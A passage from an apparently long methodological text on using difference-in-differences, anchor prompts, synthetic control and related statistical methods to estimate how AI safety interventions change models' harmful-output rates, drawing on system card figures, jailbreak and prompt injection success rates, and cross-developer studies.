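Suppose attackers invent a new technique after the first period, and it makes up 10% of A's later sample. The earlier samples contain nothing similar, so $p(1,0,x)$ is zero for these prompts and the weight would divide by zero. B's later responses don't help, because nobody knows how A and B would have compared on such attacks in the first period.

The auditor could leave the new attacks out and report the effect on the other 90% of prompts. That is legitimate if the report says so, but it leaves out what may be the most worrying part of the traffic. Another option is to treat the attacks as ordinary jailbreaks, which assumes that the old model would have resisted both equally well. A third is to calculate the limits of what is possible. If A's new model responds harmfully to 50% of the new attacks, the rate without the intervention could have been anything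 from 0% to 100%, so the effect on them lies between −50 and +50 points. With an effect of −9.4 points on everything else, the overall effect is between

$$0.9\times(-9.4)+0.1\times(-50)=-13.5$$

and −3.5 points. The range is wide, but it does show that the intervention helped. If the old model is still available, the auditor can simply run it on the new attacks, as in replay.

Overlap can also be too small to be useful. If jailbreaks had been 1% of A's earlier sample of 2,000, 20 responses would have to represent 60% of the later mix. If 30% of responses to jailbreaks were harmful, those 20 responses alone would contribute a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

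Finer categories make thin overlap more likely, but coarser ones can hide a change in the prompts. B's rate on jailbreaks rose from 40% to 45%, perhaps because attackers had learned to write better ones. A's model might have resisted the better jailbreaks more or less well than B's, and conditional parallel trends would then fail. Splitting the category by technique would help, as long as each technique had examples from the earlier period.

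### Linking tests with anchor prompts

Test designers can prepare for a change of prompts by keeping some prompts, called *anchor prompts*, in every version of a test set. The rest can change. Exam boards similarly reuse some questions in different years' papers to check whether one year's paper was harder.

Suppose an old and a new release are tested on different prompt sets that share 200 anchor prompts. On the anchor prompts, the old release gives harmful answers 12% of the time and the new one 6%, so the new release is safer on those prompts. Across the full sets, the old release's rate is 10% on the old set and the new release's is 15% on the new set, so the rest of the new set must be harder than the rest of the old one.

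*Statistical linking* uses the anchors to estimate how the old release would have scored on the new test set. A common model from educational testing gives the probability of a harmful response as

$$P(\text{harmful})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(h_x-s_m)}},$$

where $h_x$ is the difficulty of prompt $x$ and $s_m$ is the safety of model $m$. If the prompts within each set are about equally difficult, the anchors show that $s_m$ rose by 0.76. Applying the same difference to the new test set puts the old release's rate there at about 27%, compared with 15% for the new release. If the auditor instead assumed that the 6-point fall on the anchors applied everywhere, the old release's rate would be 21%. The link therefore depends on the assumed scale, and the assumption becomes more important the more the new prompts differ from the anchors.

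There also have to be many anchors. With 200 prompts, a fall from 12% to 6% means 12 harmful responses instead of 24. The 95% interval for that fall runs from 0.4 to 11.6 percentage points if the two sets of responses are treated as independent, though pairing them by prompt would narrow it somewhat. Anchors should cover the same topics as the whole test, and the developer has to keep them out of training. If a few anchors improve far more than the rest, someone should check whether they have leaked into the training data.

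When an auditor runs anchor prompts at both A and B, those prompts form a panel, while the other prompts are separate samples from each period. Sant'Anna and Xu extend their estimator to data of this kind, where some units appear in both periods and others in only one, so the auditor can use both parts.

### How OpenAI's tests have changed

Test prompts can change quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that recent models scored almost perfectly on the company's standard test of disallowed content, so the test no longer revealed small changes in safety. OpenAI planned to stop publishing results from that test and also reported results on a harder set, Production Benchmarks, with multi-turn conversations that resembled real use. Researchers can link the old series to the new one because OpenAI published results on both sets for the same models.

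OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reported disallowed-content results only on the harder set of prompts. OpenAI had built that set around its existing models' failures. In July 2026, OpenAI merged the hate and harassment categories. A merged rate is a weighted average of the two old ones, so readers can't continue either series without knowing how many prompts came from each. OpenAI also renamed "violence" as "gore", but said that the test hadn't changed.

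Some of these categories appear very small. All seven gore scores in the July card are multiples of 1/65, which suggests the category contains 65 conversations. If so, the rise in the harmful-output rate from 20.0% for GPT-5.5 to 29.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol amounts to six more failures. Replacing six easy conversations with six hard ones could produce the same rise even if the model stayed the same.

The scores for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, show how much the choice of prompts matters even when the models are the same. OpenAI gives results for two sets of attacks:

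| Share of attacks that succeeded | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors | 35.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Search and function-calling | 57.7% | 43.2% | 9.0% |

From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the success rate fell by 32 points on one set and by 14.5 on the other. Training may explain part of the difference. OpenAI said in December that its prompt injection tests, including attacks through simulated email connectors, came from the same data it had used for training.

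In September 2026 OpenAI dropped both sets because recent models had saturated them, and instead reported results on attacks by an automated attacker. On the new indirect attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was 3.8% and GPT-6 Astra's was 0.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol has results on both the old and new tests, so it can link the two series as anchor prompts do. But the link is weak because measured improvement differed so much between the two old sets.

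The tests kept changing through the autumn. On September 22, less than three weeks after publishing its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added results for the same model on updated versions of some alignment tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published in October, lists a test called MentalHealthBench that isn't in the main part of the September card. It also lists one called Blocker Deception, which appears again in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November.

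OpenAI warns against comparing scores across cards, and its results for sexual content show why. In July, it reported a harmful-output rate of 5.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, it reported 8.6% for a model of the same name, but this was an updated version tested at its lowest reasoning setting. An auditor who used the two rates as "before" and "after" figures would be studying a change of model and settings together.

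### Prompts chosen because an earlier model failed

A test built from an old model's failures favors the next model, as described earlier. The size of this advantage depends on how much the two models' failures overlap.

Suppose an old model and a new model each respond harmfully half the time to 100 prompts in a pool of 1,000 and never to the other 900, so both have a harmful-response rate of 5%. Fifty of the 100 prompts are the same for both models. A developer runs the old model once on the whole pool and builds a test from the roughly 50 prompts on which it failed.

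| | Harmful-output rate on the new test |
|---|---|
| Old model, original responses | 100% |
| Old model, fresh responses | 50% |
| New model | 25% |

The fall from 100% to 50% is luck, since the test includes only the prompts on which the old model happened to fail that day. Running the old model again removes this part of the bias. The fall from 50% to 25% remains, because all the prompts are weak spots for the old model but only half are for the new one. A test built from the new model's failures would favor the old model by the same amount.

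More generally, let $r_{\text{old}}(x)$ and $r_{\text{new}}(x)$ be the models' probabilities of responding harmfully to prompt $x$. On prompts chosen because the old model failed once, the expected difference between fresh responses from the two models is

$$\frac{E[r_{\text{old}}(x)\,r_{\text{new}}(x)]-E[r_{\text{old}}(x)^2]}{E[r_{\text{old}}(x)]}.$$

If the two models are equally safe overall and their probabilities vary equally across prompts, this is negative unless the models fail on the same prompts. A developer can avoid the problem by choosing prompts without looking at any model's responses, or by drawing equally on both models' failures.

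Dropping easy prompts has a milder effect. For its GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI shortened a jailbreak test by removing the examples that all its models had consistently handled safely. If one model fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts and another on 10, removing 800 prompts that both always handle safely raises their failure rates from 2% and 1% to 10% and 5%. The gap grows from 1 percentage point to 5, but the second model's rate is still half the first's. The comparison could still favor later releases, because the shortened test can't catch new failures on the removed prompts.

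OpenAI also tested GPT-5.2 for gender bias on more than 600 prompts that had produced high rates of bias in an older model, GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI considers these prompts about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides the scores by ten to estimate bias in normal use. A newer model may be biased on different prompts, in which case the right divisor could be smaller than ten and the estimate too low.

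It is unclear how large this bias is in practice, but it isn't always large enough to make the newer model score better. On the Production Benchmarks, OpenAI found that the main GPT-5 model did worse than GPT-4o in several categories. Factual errors allow a more direct check, because OpenAI measured them in both ordinary fact-heavy conversations and conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing errors. If selection were inflating the improvement, errors should fall more in the flagged conversations. They fell by roughly 60% in both sets for GPT-5.6 Sol, and by roughly 30% in both for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna.

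The results for sexual content were less reassuring. In the July card, GPT-5.6 Sol's harmful-output rate on the OpenAI benchmark was 5.2%, compared with 5.6% for GPT-5.5, a difference small enough to be noise. But the simulation described earlier, based on ordinary ChatGPT traffic, predicted that users would see 40% more of this content.

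## Whether different developers' harm rates would have moved in parallel

Adjusting for the mix of prompts makes the samples comparable, but difference-in-differences still assumes that developers' harm rates would have moved in parallel without the intervention. Few datasets show how closely these rates normally move together, because measuring this requires testing successive releases from several developers on the same prompts.

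### Four developers, one set of prompts

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, put 726 adversarial prompts to two generations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Alibaba. Professional red teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, wrote the prompts. Half were text only and half combined text with an image. Annotators who didn't know which model they were judging gave 82,256 ratings of how harmful the responses were. The paper's appendix gives these attack success rates:

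| Developer | Models | Older | Newer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 19% | 27% | +8 points |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% | 19% | +10 points |
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% | −7 points |
| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% | −5 points |

Suppose that OpenAI introduced a safety intervention between its two models and the other developers did not. The estimated effect is $8-10=-2$ points with Anthropic as the comparison group, $8-(-7)=+15$ with Mistral and $8-(-5)=+13$ with Alibaba. The hypothetical intervention would seem to have reduced harm slightly or increased it a lot, depending on the comparison group. If each rate comes from 726 independent responses, the standard error of each estimate is about 3 points, so chance could explain the −2 but not the +13 or the +15.

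The type of prompt matters as much as the choice of developer:

| Comparison group | Text-only prompts | Prompts with images |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | −12 points | +4 points |
| Mistral | −1 point | +29 points |
| Alibaba | −6 points | +30 points |

OpenAI's rate fell from 30% to 26% on text-only prompts but rose from 9% to 27% on prompts with images. The intervention therefore looks helpful on text and harmful on images, whichever developer is the comparison.

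This exercise is not a clean placebo test, in which the true effect is known to be zero and any nonzero estimate is an error. GPT-5 introduced the safe-completion training described earlier, and the other developers probably also changed their safety measures between the two generations, so the estimates may partly reflect real effects. Ford and colleagues tested the models from outside and say they cannot attribute the changes to particular training methods.

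The paper also reports conflicting attack success rates for GPT-4o. The main text gives 6.7% with images and 4.3% on text, while the appendix gives 9% and 30%. Using the main text's rates for all the models would make the estimates +2 to +5 points relative to Anthropic, +34 relative to Mistral and +21 relative to Alibaba. The appendix is probably the better source, because its rates match the changes between generations that the paper reports. The paper's statistical model of attack success also failed to converge fully, so its significance tests deserve little weight, though the raw rates don't depend on the model.

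### How steady the trends are

A developer is a poor comparison group if its own harm rate fluctuates between releases. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, tested four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, using an automated search to develop attacks against each model separately. The attack success rate was 21.3% for the first generation and 19.0% for the second, then rose to 33.7% and fell to 12.3%. Mitra ran the search only three times per model, too few for any difference between two models to reach statistical significance. But a single test of 400 fixed prompts showed the same rise and fall, with rates of 5.2%, 5.2%, 11.3% and 4.6%.

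If an auditor used Google as the comparison group for developer A, whose rate fell by 5 points, the estimated effect would depend mainly on when A introduced its intervention. On the fixed prompts, Google's rate rose by 6.1 points from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, which would give an estimate of −11.1 points. It then fell by 6.7 points from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, which would give an estimate of +1.7 points.

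Harm rates within one model family can also diverge. From Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, attack success fell from 83% to 2% for cybercrime and from 80% to 53% for misinformation. An auditor who treated misinformation as an untargeted harm would credit Google with a 55-point effect, even if Google had done nothing aimed specifically at cybercrime.

The largest comparison of developers concerns insecure code, which is a different harm from answering a malicious request. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, had 32 models from seven developers write programs for 119 tasks, with 100 attempts at each. They measured the share of programs that worked but failed a security test. These are the changes in that share for each developer's flagship models:

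| Developer | First to second model | Second to third model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −20.5 points | +3.0 points |
| Google | −6.5 points | +3.8 points |
| DeepSeek | −1.1 points | −8.3 points |
| MiniMax | +1.0 point | −6.6 points |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | +0.5 points | −5.5 points |
| Moonshot | +0.5 points | −4.2 points |
| Z.ai | −1.4 points | −3.2 points |

If OpenAI had introduced an intervention with its second model, the estimate would be between −14 and −21.5 points, an apparent improvement whichever of the six developers was used for comparison. If OpenAI had instead intervened with its third model, the estimate would be −0.8 points against Google and between +6.2 and +11.3 against the others. The choice of comparison group therefore matters most when the effect is modest.

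The models in each column also come from different periods. OpenAI's three flagships span almost 26 months, from May 2024 to July 2026, while MiniMax's span less than six. Difference-in-differences removes a shared change only if both groups' measurements cover the same months, so an auditor should match releases by date instead of by generation.

In both studies, OpenAI's most recent change was close to that of another large American developer, which suggests that comparison groups should resemble the treated developer. The evidence is thin, though. In the code study, the share of insecure programs fell three times as much at OpenAI as at Google from each developer's first model to its second.

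*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found steadier progress. Huang and colleagues tested eight GPT models and four Llama models with 11 known attack methods, and attack success generally fell with newer releases in both families. Their result for GPT models may differ from Ford and colleagues' because developers can train against published attacks more easily than against newly written prompts. Huang and colleagues also counted an attack as successful only if the response fully answered the malicious question. But the two families' trends are parallel only if their rates fell by the same amount.

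### Intervening after a bad release

Developers often adopt a safety measure because their last release did badly. As with the job-training applicants described earlier, part of the recovery would have happened anyway.

Economists call this problem Ashenfelter's dip, after Orley Ashenfelter, who studied the drop in earnings before people join such programs. Zhang (2026), in *Causal Inference under Dynamic Selection and Latent Heterogeneity*, shows that the comparison group can add to the error. If each year's earnings are independent of the last, people who didn't join had a better than average year, so their earnings would fall on average while the participants' recovered.

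As noted earlier, difference-in-differences can handle a developer that intervenes because its rate is habitually high. The trouble comes when the rate is temporarily high. Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, work out how much of a difference this makes. Let $\rho$ be the share of a developer's deviation from the average that would persist into the next period without an intervention. If developers decide using only information from before the intervention, then

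$$\text{bias}=(\rho-1)\left(E[Y\mid D=1,T=0]-E[Y\mid D=0,T=0]\right).$$

The term in the second set of brackets is the gap between the two groups before the intervention. For the invented developers A and B, that gap is $12-10=2$ points. Subtracting the bias from the usual estimate of −3 gives

$$\text{effect}=(7-8)-\rho\,(12-10).$$

If the whole gap would have persisted, $\rho$ is 1 and the effect is −3 points. If half of it would have persisted, the effect is −2. If none of it would have, the effect is −1, which is the simple difference between A and B in the later period.

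More generally, Ghanem and colleagues show that the more information developers use when deciding whether to intervene, the stronger the assumptions needed about how their rates change. An auditor who places no restrictions on how developers decide has to assume that every developer's rate would have changed by the same amount without the intervention, which is rarely plausible.

They test the formula on a version of the job-training data discussed earlier. The difference-in-differences estimate of the program's effect on annual earnings was \$3,621, compared with \$1,794 in the experiment, so the bias was \$1,827. Before the program, the trainees had earned \$12,119 less than the comparison group. About 70% of a person's deviation from average earnings persisted in the comparison group, so the formula predicts a bias of about \$3,700. If the trainees would also have had another unexpected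 shortfall like the one before the program, the predicted bias falls to about \$1,650, close to the actual \$1,827. A check of the groups' earlier trends had found no significant difference.

A large initial gap makes an estimate fragile. In the four-developer study, OpenAI's first rate was 43 points below Mistral's. If that gap would have shrunk by 35% without any intervention, the +15-point estimate would disappear. Developers with high rates may well catch up, since they can adopt methods that others have already tried. The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic was only 10 points, so a 35% reduction would change the estimate from that comparison by 3.5 points.

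Zhang shows that comparing A with developers that had the same rate before the intervention can fail if the decision to intervene depends on both a developer's usual rate and its latest one. Suppose two developers each have a rate of 12%, but one is always near 12% and the other is usually near 8% and has just had a bad release. If the second developer intervenes because its latest rate is unusually high, that rate will probably fall by about 4 points whether or not the intervention works, while the first developer's will not. *Matching ≤ Hybrid ≤ Difference in Differences* (2024) notes that whether matching on earlier outcomes reduces the bias or makes it worse is still an open question.

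Zhang proposes using long histories to find units with similar usual levels and similar recent outcomes. In a reanalysis of US family planning programs, this method found a larger fall in births than difference-in-differences did, although one might expect difference-in-differences to exaggerate the fall because counties with higher recent birth rates were more likely to get a program. An auditor therefore can't assume that the bias always makes the intervention look more effective than it was. The method also needs many units with long records, which a handful of AI developers can't provide.

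If a developer acts because 12% of 200 test responses were harmful, that figure has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, and some of the high result may be sampling noise. The auditor can easily remove the part of the dip caused by this noise by testing the old release again and using only the new responses for the "before" figure. Retesting doesn't remove the part caused by a genuine flaw that the developer would have fixed anyway.

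### Changes in ability and refusals

Trends can also diverge because developers improve their models' abilities at different speeds. A model gives a harmful answer only if it doesn't refuse and is able to produce one. Huang and colleagues found that smaller models sometimes had lower attack success rates because they couldn't follow the complicated prompts. Their confused or irrelevant answers didn't count as successful attacks.

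Suppose developer A's old model tries to comply with 20% of malicious requests and gives a usable answer in 40% of those cases. Its harmful-output rate is $0.20\times0.40=8\%$. The new model is more capable and succeeds in 80% of its attempts, but a new safety measure cuts its attempts to 12% of requests. The rate rises to $0.12\times0.80=9.6\%$. Without the measure, it would have been $0.20\times0.80=16\%$, so the measure reduced harmful outputs by 6.4 points. If developer B's model didn't change and its rate stayed the same, difference-in-differences would wrongly estimate that the measure increased harmful outputs by 1.6 points.

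More capable models can also fail in new ways. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that older flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek solved one kind of task with a plain text search. The newest ones used a more flexible form of pattern matching, which left the program open to attacks that exhaust its computing resources. Across three Google flagships, the share of programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%, and the share that both worked and were secure rose by about as much, so the share that worked but were insecure barely changed.

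A release may also change a model's refusal policy. Ford and colleagues found that the newer GPT and Claude models gave far fewer outright refusals than their predecessors, while the newer Qwen model gave more. Attack success rose for GPT and Claude and fell for Qwen. This is consistent with refusals causing some of the difference, but Pixtral's attack success also fell, even though its newer model refused slightly less often. A developer may reduce refusals because its old model turned away too many harmless requests. If it adds an output filter in the same release, an auditor who compares it with a developer whose refusal policy hasn't changed will underestimate the filter's benefit.

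Mitra reports that from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, the share of attacks that the model didn't refuse fell from 69% to 34%, while the share that produced a harmful response fell from 34% to 12%. Reporting both rates helps an auditor see whether a model refused more often or gave safer answers when it didn't refuse, but it doesn't show which training change was responsible.

### When rivals copy the intervention

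Spillovers are likely because AI developers read one another's papers, hire one another's staff and study one another's products. If a share $s$ of the effect $\tau$ reaches B, and trends would otherwise have been parallel, then

$$\text{estimate}=\tau-s\tau=(1-s)\,\tau.$$

If B copied the method completely and benefited just as much, the estimate would be zero, even if the method greatly reduced harmful outputs at both developers.

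A developer can also copy another's safety behavior unintentionally through distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a stronger one. If B distills A's new model, B's model may learn to refuse some of the same requests. That would lower B's harm rate, and the estimate would understate the effect of A's intervention. But B's model might instead gain the abilities of A's model without its safeguards, especially if A's safeguard is a separate filter that removes harmful text after the model has written it. B's harm rate could then rise, and the estimate would exaggerate the effect.

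An auditor can reduce the risk that B copied from A by using a release from B that finished training before A's model or method became public, though this shortens the period available to study. An old version of B's model with no updates carries even less risk of copying, but it would miss any improvements that the rest of the industry made.

A third developer can help measure the spillover. Suppose the estimated effect is −3 points when A is compared with B, which had access to A's method, and −4 when A is compared with C, which did not. If B and C would otherwise have moved in parallel, copying accounts for 1 point of B's improvement. Newer statistical methods don't generally solve the problem. Zhang, for example, also assumes no spillovers.

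### Points, proportions and odds

The choice between points and proportions, mentioned earlier, matters a great deal when developers start at very different rates, as in this invented example:

| | Before | After | Change in points | Change in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 20% | 10% | −10 | −50% |
| Comparison | 4% | 1% | −3 | −75% |

In percentage points, the estimate is $-10-(-3)=-7$. But the treated developer's rate fell by half, while the comparison developer's fell by three quarters. If the treated developer's rate would also have fallen by three quarters without the intervention, it would have been 5%, so the actual rate of 10% suggests that the intervention raised the harm rate by 5 points. The four measured rates aren't enough to tell whether the intervention helped, because they don't show whether the two developers' rates would otherwise have fallen by the same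 number of points or by the same proportion.

Using points can also give impossible answers. If the developer at 4% had been the treated one and the developer at 20% the comparison, the counterfactual rate would be $4-10=-6\%$. Boussim (2026), in *Compositional Difference-in-Differences*, avoids this by assuming that trends are parallel in log-odds. The odds are the probability of a harmful response divided by the probability of a harmless one, and with two outcomes the assumption is

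$$\text{odds}_{A,1}(0)=\text{odds}_{A,0}\times\frac{\text{odds}_{B,1}}{\text{odds}_{B,0}}.$$

The left side is A's counterfactual odds in the later period. Converting these odds to a rate always gives a value between 0% and 100%. For the developer that fell from 20% to 10%, the counterfactual is 5.7%, so the estimated effect is +4.3 percentage points. If the two developers swap roles, the counterfactual is 1.8% instead of −6%.

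The choice of scale also changes the estimates from the real data in the four-developer study. With Anthropic as the comparison group, the estimate for OpenAI is −2 points if trends are parallel in points, −9 if they are parallel in log-odds and −13 if they are parallel in proportions. With Mistral, the estimates are +15, +12 and +10.

Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, find three cases in which the choice of scale doesn't affect whether parallel trends holds: the treatment is as good as randomly assigned, the untreated outcomes have the same distribution in both periods, or the population is a mixture of one group that fits the first case and another that fits the second. Roth and colleagues add that most studies using difference-in-differences probably don't meet these conditions.

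If each response scores 0 or 1, replacing those numbers with any other two doesn't affect whether trends are parallel. This result, from Roth and Sant'Anna, concerns transforming the score of each response. An auditor who takes the logarithm of a developer's overall harm rate is transforming an average, so the result doesn't remove the conflict between parallel trends in percentage points and parallel trends in proportions.

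Their result applies more directly to graded harm, such as the five-point ratings in the four-developer study. An auditor could count an "extremely harmful" response as five times as bad as a harmless one, or a hundred times. Trends are parallel under every such choice only if the share of responses at or below each level of harm also follows parallel trends. Roth and Sant'Anna suggest checking whether this condition implies a negative share at any level, which would be impossible. In their analysis of US minimum wages, it implied negative numbers of workers at some wages in the data from 2007 to 2015, so the choice of scale mattered. The data from 2010 to 2015 passed the check, but passing doesn't prove that trends are parallel on every scale.

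A similar choice arises when refusals form a category of their own. Suppose that before the intervention, A's model refused 50% of prompts, answered 38% safely and answered 12% harmfully. B's shares went from 40%, 50% and 10% to 30%, 62% and 8%. Boussim multiplies each of A's earlier shares by the growth of the same share at B, then rescales the results to add up to 100%:

$$\frac{12\times(8/10)}{50\times(30/40)+38\times(62/50)+12\times(8/10)}=10.2\%.$$

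The method gives A a counterfactual rate of harmful answers of 10.2% if refusals and safe answers are separate categories, and 9.6% if they are combined. A's actual rate is 7%, so the estimated effect is −3.2 points with three categories and −2.6 points with two. The auditor has to decide which version better describes the developers' behavior. The three-category version has the advantage of also giving counterfactual shares for refusals and safe answers.

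For rates near zero, it is usually better to compare proportional changes or changes in log-odds than changes in percentage points. The first two are almost the same when nearly all responses are harmless, because the odds are then close to the rate. A general improvement in training is more likely to prevent some fraction of failures than to lower the rate by a fixed number of points. If B's harmful-output rate falls from 2% to 1%, assuming an equal change in points would predict that A's rate falls from 0.05% to −0.95%, which is impossible. Assuming an equal proportional change would predict a fall to 0.025%.

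Small counts make proportions noisy, however. A rate based on eight harmful responses has a standard error of about 35% of its value. If the later sample from B contains no harmful responses, the logarithm of its rate is undefined. Boussim suggests adding a small amount to every count, but the result then depends on the amount, so collecting more responses is the better solution. Suppose B goes from eight harmful responses in 2,000 to none. Adding 0.5 to the harmful count in each period implies that the rate fell by 94%, while adding 1 implies 89%. If A started at 2%, its counterfactual rate would be about 0.12% with the first adjustment and 0.22% with the second.

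An auditor can assume parallel trends on one scale and report the effect on another, for example by assuming parallel trends in log-odds, computing A's counterfactual rate and reporting harmful responses prevented per 100,000. Before looking at the results, the auditor should explain why developers' rates would move in parallel on the chosen scale. Earlier releases can help the auditor choose, but Roth and Sant'Anna warn that trends that were parallel on several scales can later diverge on some of them.

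### Building a better comparison group

No single developer may resemble A, but a combination of several might. The *synthetic control* method builds one as follows.

1. Collect harmful-output rates for A and several untreated developers over many periods before the intervention, using the same test throughout.
2. Give each untreated developer $j$ a weight $w_j$ of zero or more, with the weights adding up to 1.
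3. Choose the weights that make the combined rate follow A's earlier rate as closely as possible.
4. Apply the same weights after the intervention. The estimated effect is A's rate minus the combined rate, $Y_{A,1}-\sum_j w_jY_{j,1}$.

The four-developer study has only one earlier period, which is too few to choose the weights reliably. A mixture of two thirds Anthropic and one third Alibaba matches OpenAI's first rate of 19%. Its later rate is 24%, so the estimate is +3 points. A mixture of 81% Anthropic and 19% Mistral also matches and gives +1. Both estimates are much closer to zero than the +13 and +15 from using Alibaba or Mistral alone, but one matching rate is weak evidence that either mixture would have followed OpenAI's trend. A mixture that matched OpenAI over many releases would be more convincing.

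Synthetic control can't match some developers well. Anthropic's first rate, 9%, was the lowest of the four, so no mixture of the others could equal it. The method also needs comparison developers that were unaffected by the intervention and didn't introduce major safety measures of their own. Park, Lipkovich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proximal Difference-in-Differences for Causal Learning under Confounding and Outcome Drift* that the theoretical support for synthetic control relies on long records and many comparison units.

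They propose a different remedy for hidden causes of diverging trends. Suppose each developer's untreated rate depends on some unmeasured quality $U$, such as how capable its model is, and that the importance of this quality changes over time:

$$Y_{d,t}(0)=\alpha_d+\lambda_t+\gamma_tU_d.$$

Here $\alpha_d$ is the developer's usual level, $\lambda_t$ is the shared change and $\gamma_t$ is the effect of $U$ in period $t$. Subtracting B's change from A's leaves a bias of $(\gamma_1-\gamma_0)(U_A-U_B)$. The bias is zero only if $U$ has the same effect in both periods or the developers have the same $U$. If attacks become more complicated and only capable models can follow them, $\gamma_t$ rises and the harm rate will grow faster for the developer with more capable models.

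*Proximal* methods use two measured stand-ins for $U$. Park and colleagues developed theirs for clinical trials in which the control patients eventually switch to the treatment, so researchers have to estimate the longer-term trend from untreated patients elsewhere. For AI users, one stand-in, $W$, might be a user's past activity on an unrelated feature. It has to reflect $U$ but must not depend on the user's group once $U$ is taken into account. The other, $Z$, might be a technical limit on who could receive an early update. It helps determine which group a user joins but has no separate influence on the trend in harmful outputs.

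The method looks for a function $d(W,X)$ that predicts changes in the untreated group, where $X$ contains other measured features:

$$E[Y_1-Y_0-d(W,X)\mid Z,X,D=0]=0.$$

The average of $d(W,X)$ in the treated group then gives the change that group would have had without the intervention. This requires parallel trends among users with the same $X$ and $U$, users of every relevant kind in both groups, and no spillovers. The stand-ins must also vary enough with $U$ to capture its influence, a condition statisticians call completeness.

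Auditors would find it hard to use the method on developers, because there are too few developers to learn the function $d$. They might use it in a staged launch with thousands of users. But $Y_1-Y_0$ is the change for one user, so auditors with only a separate sample of users from each period would need to adapt the method. They would still have to defend the choice of $W$ and $Z$, since the data can't prove that either is a valid stand-in.

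## Interventions adopted at different times and to different degrees

Developers A and B were easy to compare because A adopted its intervention in full between two periods and B never adopted it. In practice, several developers may adopt the same safety measure months apart, and one may apply it much more widely than another. An auditor then needs to measure *exposure*, also called the dose, which is how much of the intervention a release received.

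| Measure of exposure | Example | What an outsider can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic behind a filter | 0.8 if the filter checks 80% of responses | Whether a product has the filter, but not the share |
| Share of training data changed | 0.3 if the developer rewrote 30% of its safety training examples | Nothing, unless the developer publishes it |
| Releases since adoption | 2 for the second release with the intervention | The exact count, if the developer announced the adoption |

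An outsider who sends the same test prompts through a developer's app and its API may find that a filter works only in the app. To calculate the share of traffic the filter covers, the outsider would also need to know how many responses go through each channel. The number of releases since adoption is much easier to find, but two developers on their second release with a filter may be filtering very different shares of their traffic.

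### An early adopter as the comparison group

Suppose three developers, E, F and G, each ship three releases on the same dates. E adopts an intervention at release 2, F adopts it at release 3 and G never does. Economists call this pattern *staggered adoption*. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each developer's rate of harmful outputs would have stayed constant without the intervention.

| Harmful-output rate | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 |
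|---|---|---|---|
| E (adopts at release 2) | 20% | 16% | 12% |
| F (adopts at release 3) | 15% | 15% | 11% |
| G (never adopts) | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The effect at E is −4 points at first and −8 points one release later, perhaps because E keeps retraining its filter on new attacks. The effect at F is −4 points. An auditor with no data on G might try to estimate F's effect by using E as the comparison group between releases 2 and 3, since E had the intervention in both. But E's rate was still falling because the effect was still growing, and

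$$(11-15)-(12-16)=0.$$

The estimate is zero, even though the intervention lowered F's rate by 4 points. If the effect fades, the comparison overstates the reduction instead. For example, if attackers had learned to evade E's filter, so that its effect shrank from −4 to −1, the estimate would be −7.

An auditor can easily make this comparison without noticing. With several groups and periods, researchers usually run the kind of regression used in the petition study, which economists call *two-way fixed effects*. Goodman-Bacon (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing*, proved that its estimate is a weighted average of all the two-group, two-period comparisons in the data, including those that use early adopters as the comparison for later ones. With only E and F,

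$$\hat\beta=\mu\,\hat\beta_{E\text{ against }F}+(1-\mu)\,\hat\beta_{F\text{ against }E},\qquad \mu=\frac{1-\bar D_E}{1-(\bar D_E-\bar D_F)},$$

where $\bar D$ is the share of a developer's releases that had the intervention. That share is 2/3 for E and 1/3 for F, so $\mu$ is 1/2. Comparing E with F between releases 1 and 2 correctly gives −4, and comparing F with E between releases 2 and 3 gives 0. The regression averages them to −2 points, while the three true effects average −5.3.

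Rewriting the estimate in terms of those effects shows where it goes wrong:

$$\hat\beta=1\times(-4)+\tfrac12\times(-4)-\tfrac12\times(-8)=-2.$$

E's effect in release 3 has a negative weight, so a larger reduction in harmful outputs there makes the intervention look less effective in the regression. If that effect had been −14 points, the estimate would be +1, and the intervention would appear to increase harmful outputs. Including G in the regression brings the estimate to −4, which is closer to the truth, but E's −8 still has no weight.

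The error can be large in real data. Goodman-Bacon reanalyzed a study of divorce laws in US states, which began at different times to let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. The regression implied about 3 fewer suicides per million women, but it understated the average effect, which was closer to 5 fewer, because the effects changed over time. The petition study avoided the problem because its data ended before Australian writers got the tool.

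The effects of safety measures may well grow over time, as those of other changes in technology do. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose programmers started using AI coding tools in different months. A programmer's output rose by about 12% at first, then kept rising with use, eventually reaching about 1.5 times its earlier level.

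### Comparing only with developers that have not adopted

Callaway and Sant'Anna propose a remedy in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018). They estimate a separate effect for each group of adopters in each period, where a group is everyone who adopted at the same time. For the group that adopted in period $g$, the effect in period $t$ is

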